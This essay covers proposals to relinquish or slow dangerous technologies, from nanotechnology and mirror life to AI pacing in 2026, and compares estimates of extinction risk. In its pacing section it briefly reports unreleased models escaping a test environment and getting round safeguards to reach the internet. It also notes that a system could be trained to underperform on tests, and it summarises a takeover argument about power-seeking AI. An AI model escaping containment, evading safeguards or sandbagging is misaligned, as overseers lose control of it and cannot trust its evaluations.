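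Even a shield that cannot copy itself does not fully answer Joy's objection. The machines in Freitas's most ambitious scheme would together take up less than half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool, yet they would visit every plant and animal cell about once a year. If a fault made them misidentify healthy cells as threats, they could destroy living things at the same rate. A designer could reduce this danger by making the inspecting machines harmless and keeping the destroying machines in storage, but this would slow the response, and attackers that copy themselves in 100 seconds would leave little time for it.

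The objection is weaker against simpler defences such as respirators, vaccines and nets that filter dust from the air, which cannot attack the whole biosphere. Joy rejected shields in general because of the risks of the most dangerous kind.

### Kurzweil's and Freitas's narrower bans

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) largely agrees with Joy about the dangers, and says he often defends Joy's forecasts against sceptics. They disagree about how much to give up. Kaczynski would have renounced all modern technology, and Joy was ready to give up broad fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil wants "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would rule out only particular designs.

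He argues that nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller devices, which many groups pursue for different reasons, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. Stopping biotechnology would mean telling millions of people with cancer that research into new treatments had ended because somebody might misuse it. Stopping technological progress altogether would be "economic suicide" for any country that tried it.

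Kurzweil supports a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He would also consider banning replicators that carry their own instructions. In Ralph Merkle's *broadcast architecture*, each machine must get its instructions from a secure central computer, so the operator can stop the copying by ending the transmission. Regulators, defences designed for each technology and computer-assisted police surveillance would provide further protection. Kurzweil cites computer viruses as a partial precedent. He says the damage they do is far less than a thousandth of the value we get from computers and networks, and he expects people to respond much more strongly to replicators that can kill.

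Merkle's design protects well against accidents, but an attacker would not use it, and whoever captured the central computer would control every machine. As Kurzweil acknowledges, the design is also impossible in biology, where every cell carries its own instructions. It therefore offers no protection against living organisms, the only replicators that already exist outside computers.

Freitas proposed a similar limit. He called for an immediate international moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves without human help. He exempted biological experiments, which American guidelines already covered, and computer simulations, which defenders would need. Besides the infrared satellites, he wanted a long research programme on detecting and fighting replicators. Joy might have objected to exempting simulations, because he wanted to limit knowledge, and a simulation good enough to test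 a defence could also help someone design an attacking replicator.

These bans would cost industry very little, which makes them easier to accept than Joy's, but they are harder to police by his own rule. A forbidden machine might differ from a legal one only in a few parts or lines of code, while inspectors enforcing a total ban on nanotechnology would only need to find a nanotechnology laboratory.

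In his reply, excerpted by the Foresight Institute, Michael Dertouzos asks how people can judge in advance which inventions to forgo when they still cannot agree whether cars have done more good than harm. That judgment is hard to make for a whole field with thousands of uses, but much easier for a machine whose only distinctive ability is to eat forests and copy itself. Berg and his colleagues could postpone some genetic engineering experiments and change the rules as they learned more, so they did not need to predict whether the field would do more good than harm.

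### Would bans drive the work underground?

Kurzweil's main practical argument is that abandoning a broad field would push it underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. According to the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he continued to argue that these technologies "cannot be stopped" and that the only choice was a race to develop defences and legal standards.

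In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More points out that people failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He calls voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and says that enforcing it would produce a "frightening dystopia".

The nuclear record is better than More suggests. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine countries have it now, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Controls that slow the spread of a weapon can be very valuable when the danger grows with the number of people who have it.

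Biopreparat is the best evidence for Kurzweil's view, since this vast secret programme grew while a ban was in force. It was adopting new genetic techniques for weapons in the same years that scientists were debating the safety of those techniques at Asilomar. But a superpower ran Biopreparat, whereas a small terrorist group depends heavily on published methods, trained recruits and commercial equipment, all of which would become scarcer if open research stopped. Kurzweil assumes that underground development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but secrecy and a shortage of colleagues would impede it considerably.

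The same shortage would affect people developing vaccines and other defences. A ban is therefore most attractive where the forbidden work contributes little to defence.

### Forgoing mirror life

Mirror organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, meet most of the conditions under which restraint has worked. An army could not aim them or protect its own country's crops from them. Few laboratories could attempt to make one, and many of them rely on public grants. Most of the expected medicines need only individual mirror molecules, which nobody proposes to ban. It is not surprising that researchers have so far kept to their voluntary halt, or that the US government was willing to cut off funding.

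Biologists could resume their work on recombinant DNA after 1975 because they could test weakened bacteria in secure laboratories and see that the worst fears were wrong. But nobody can safely run the equivalent test on a mirror cell, so people might have to refrain from making one for decades. Meanwhile, the necessary techniques will probably become cheaper, and the number of laboratories able to use them could grow from a few to thousands. A voluntary agreement among colleagues would then no longer be enough, and a small laboratory making mirror cells would be hard to detect.

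### Slowing AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in 2023, published a statement seeking a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Such a ban is fine-grained relinquishment in Kurzweil's sense, because it would leave most uses of AI alone. But developers cannot be sure how capable a system will be until they have trained it, so forbidden and permitted work may look the same until very late in development.

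According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories of the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter wanted government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a decision to use those tools. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear in a given country or worldwide. *AI 2040*, the project's own plan, puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the project now thinks that starting at home may be better.

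Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* includes the AI safety advocate Daniel Eth's explanation of the difference between pausing and pacing. Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to a car that is already going 65 miles an hour. Another commenter sympathised but had no idea how anyone would measure the speed.

AI companies did stop some of their work in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI halted part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. The next day Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that no formal agreement bound the companies, although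 the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with its main point. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement on something so critical, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. One was President Donald Trump, who the Associated Press reported at the end of the month had vowed never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

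On 30 November Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last until at least January. OpenAI had delayed training again in September after a model got round its safeguards and reached the internet, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, stressed that no incident had prompted his company's decision. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

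The six-week delay is some evidence that a company can put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic announced it eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion. But the delay is longer than the one-month lead that the AI Futures Project gives the front-runner in its 2026 scenario, so a company that often paused alone could soon fall behind.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. At present this would slow progress only slightly. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 12%. If AI systems designing their own successors cut the cycle to a week, the same wait would triple it. However fast training became, the company could not get through more than 26 generations a year, so the rule would limit an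 intelligence explosion if every leading developer followed it.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing limits, which could change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such a limit would need an agreed scale for intelligence, but today's tests mostly measure particular skills. A company could also appear to stay under the limit by training a system to do worse on the tests.

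AI meets one condition for successful control better than Joy expected, because only a few companies can train the most capable models, and their data centres are too large and use too much electricity to hide. Inspectors would still have to go inside to learn what the computers were doing. In military value and profit, AI is closer to the atomic bomb than to recombinant DNA, and it involves far more money than either did. Past cases suggest that companies would choose short pauses for themselves and that rivals would reach no binding agreement, which is roughly what happened in 2026.

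Amodei now wants a federal law. According to UA.News, his proposals would require companies to assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a regulator could forbid the release of a dangerous one. Independent experts would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Lotz also reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Such a law would let American companies slow down without falling behind one another, but they could still fall behind Chinese companies.

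## How likely extinction is, and why estimates differ

How much people should give up to avoid extinction depends partly on how likely it is. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30% or more, and Ray Kurzweil, who thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through" but acknowledged that he was known as an optimist.

Leslie's figure comes from his book *The End of the World* (1996) and covers the next five centuries, which works out at about 7% a century. He surveyed the dangers, from nuclear war and disease to physics experiments, and made an overall judgement. He also defended the *doomsday argument*, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised. If humanity lasts for a very long time, we are among the first tiny fraction of people who will ever live, which would be a surprising coincidence. Our early place in the order of births is therefore some evidence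 that humanity will die out fairly soon. The argument is only a reason to raise an existing estimate of the risk, and can't produce an estimate by itself.

Kurzweil gives no time frame or calculation in the remark Joy quotes. His estimate seems to rest on a general confidence that defences would keep up with the dangers. A "better than even" chance of survival allows a risk of up to 50%, so Kurzweil, though an optimist, may have thought extinction more likely than Leslie did.

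### Multiplying the steps

The reasoning behind later estimates is more explicit. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the takeover argument into six premises about events before 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied these probabilities together.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
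|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the value of power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
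| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone survives, so Carlsmith's 5% is not an estimate of extinction.

Small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability of the third premise is 30%, 40% or 50%. Other researchers who reviewed the report gave their own probabilities, and their totals ranged from far below one in a million to more than 75%.

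In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI cannot explain the whole increase, because even certainty about the first two premises would raise the estimate only to 9.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other premises.

Critics object that the steps are not independent. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid, since each of Carlsmith's probabilities already assumes the earlier premises. But people find it hard to fully imagine a world in which those premises have come true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a disaster takes three steps, each with an 80% chance if AI is hard to control and a 20% chance if it is easy. Someone who ignored the connection between the steps would give each one 50% and arrive at 12.5%. The right answer is 26%, because the first failure is a sign that AI is hard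 to control, so further failures are more likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a related mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. A writer can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. Carlsmith's list also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as an engineered plague, which a full estimate would have to include.

### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran its *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, mostly in particular risks such as AI, nuclear war and disease. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then debated them in mixed teams. The organisers paid for accuracy on short-term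 questions. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers also rewarded persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of other participants' answers.

The tournament's median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. The gap varied by cause. Experts on AI put extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Experts put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and extinction from engineered pathogens at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result for AI as near 3%, which is only the experts' estimate.

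Participants also forecast the chance of a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median was 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear war. Comparing these with their extinction figures suggests that they expected about one AI catastrophe in four to go on to kill nearly everyone, but only about one nuclear catastrophe in 15. This is a rough guide to the chance of survival, *Q*, that each group had in mind. (The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, which by several estimates would be enough to revive the species.)

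Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. In a follow-up study, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Their estimates were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at roughly 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become so dangerous, and how much time people would have to prepare.

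Both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. On a set of AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%.

That is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will advance, but a much weaker reason to doubt them on whether advanced AI would kill people. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions, and the participants with the best records were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

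### Asking AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who work on AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the main question on risk, respondents estimate how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead, with no deadline given, to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because this includes disempowerment, someone who expected machines to take permanent control but treat people kindly could answer 90% without expecting anyone to die.

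The latest results, published in September 2026, are based on answers researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, notes that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

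The response rate was so low that the result could be misleading if worried researchers were more likely to reply. In the 2023 edition, most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't reply. According to Portfolio, the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their work.

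The answers also depend on wording. In 2023 some researchers answered a question only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the main question, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. In the 2024 edition, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give an even chance of all occupations being automatable until 2098, 56 years later. Researchers whose answers shift this much with the wording probably don't have a settled probability of extinction in mind.

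Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from the audience of a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer before the event was about 50%. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the main question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of researchers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk because, as Kauk points out, they probably repeat what people have written, including earlier surveys, so adding their answers to the researchers' would count the same opinions twice.

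### The estimates side by side

Hardly anyone has estimated the risk from nanotechnology, but Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked about it in an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. Toby Ord gave his own estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020), but no separate figure for nanotechnology. For groups, the table gives the median estimate.

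| Estimate | Outcome and horizon | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction before 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 5% from weapons, 0.5% from an accident |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | None given |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe through loss of power to AI by 2070 | 5% (later over 10%) | None given | None given | None given |
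| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | Not asked |
| Experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | Not asked |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

The highest figures for AI all include outcomes in which people survive. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 25% chance of killing everyone. Multiplying that by Carlsmith's original estimate of 5.4% for a permanent loss of power puts the chance of extinction at roughly 1.4%, which is between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The result depends on two people's guesses, but it shows how much of the apparent disagreement could come from estimating different outcomes.

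Judgements about extinction risk can follow fashion. The 2008 participants thought nanotechnological weapons as likely to end humanity as superintelligent AI. Interest in such weapons then faded, though no experiment had shown that they were impossible, and the organisers of the 2022 tournament did not ask about them.

Individuals disagree even more than groups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance of "doom" from below 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that people mean different things by the word. Several employees of AI companies gave figures after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could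 kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no deadline. It also gives a figure from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Estimates of lesser catastrophes are easily mistaken for estimates of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of one or more such catastrophes would be at least 85%, but the researchers warn against combining the estimates because the categories overlap, according to GlobeNewswire's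 *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

### Whether the numbers are worth having

Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy's essay, a revised calculation cut the estimated risk to three in a million, and Edward Teller later ruled it out. The physicists could compare the energy that burning air would release with the energy it would lose, but nobody has a similar equation for the goals of a future AI or the intentions of a terrorist.

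Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a believable probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. They say extinction by AI has neither, so estimates of it rest only on personal judgement. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, similarly says in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

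Experience will not settle the matter either. Extinction would leave almost nobody to compare the estimates, and survival through the century would favor the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03.

The RAND team doubted that such estimates were much use for policy and gave none, asking instead what each route to extinction would require. A figure of 10% doesn't help a minister decide what to do, and two advisers who agree on it may fear entirely different things. But a minister who learns that deliberately heating the planet would take hundreds of millions of tonnes of industrial gas knows what inspectors should look for. Hanania objects that non-experts can usually trust experts who agree, but the surveys show that these experts agree on nothing.

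The main defence of these estimates is that governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction anyway. A government that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were negligible. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much a government that cared equally about everyone's welfare would pay to reduce the risk from AI, and conclude that a large investment in safety would be worthwhile even if the probability of catastrophe were low. With 8.2 billion people alive, even a 0.38% chance of losing nearly all of them amounts to an expected 31 million deaths.

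The dispute between superforecasters and experts hardly matters for modest precautions. One of Hanania's readers commented that chances of 2% and 17% would call for very similar policies. That is convincing when the policy is more research or better monitoring, but less so when it is a long ban on a technology that might cure diseases. A government considering such a ban would want to know whether the risk was 3% or 0.03%, and nobody can reliably tell those apart.

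Low forecasts, even accurate ones, can also mislead people about whether governments need to act. Some people give a low figure because they expect governments to step in, so their forecasts are not a reason for governments to do nothing.

Conditional forecasts partly avoid this problem. In May and June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and remained a capable assistant, and 10% if it progressed fast enough to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The fivefold difference is more useful to governments than either figure because they can influence the pace of AI. The experts could be wrong about the level of risk but still right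 that faster progress increases it. Their main reason was that it leaves less time to adapt. But the comparison does not show how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce the risk, since progress might also be slow because AI turned out to be harder to build.
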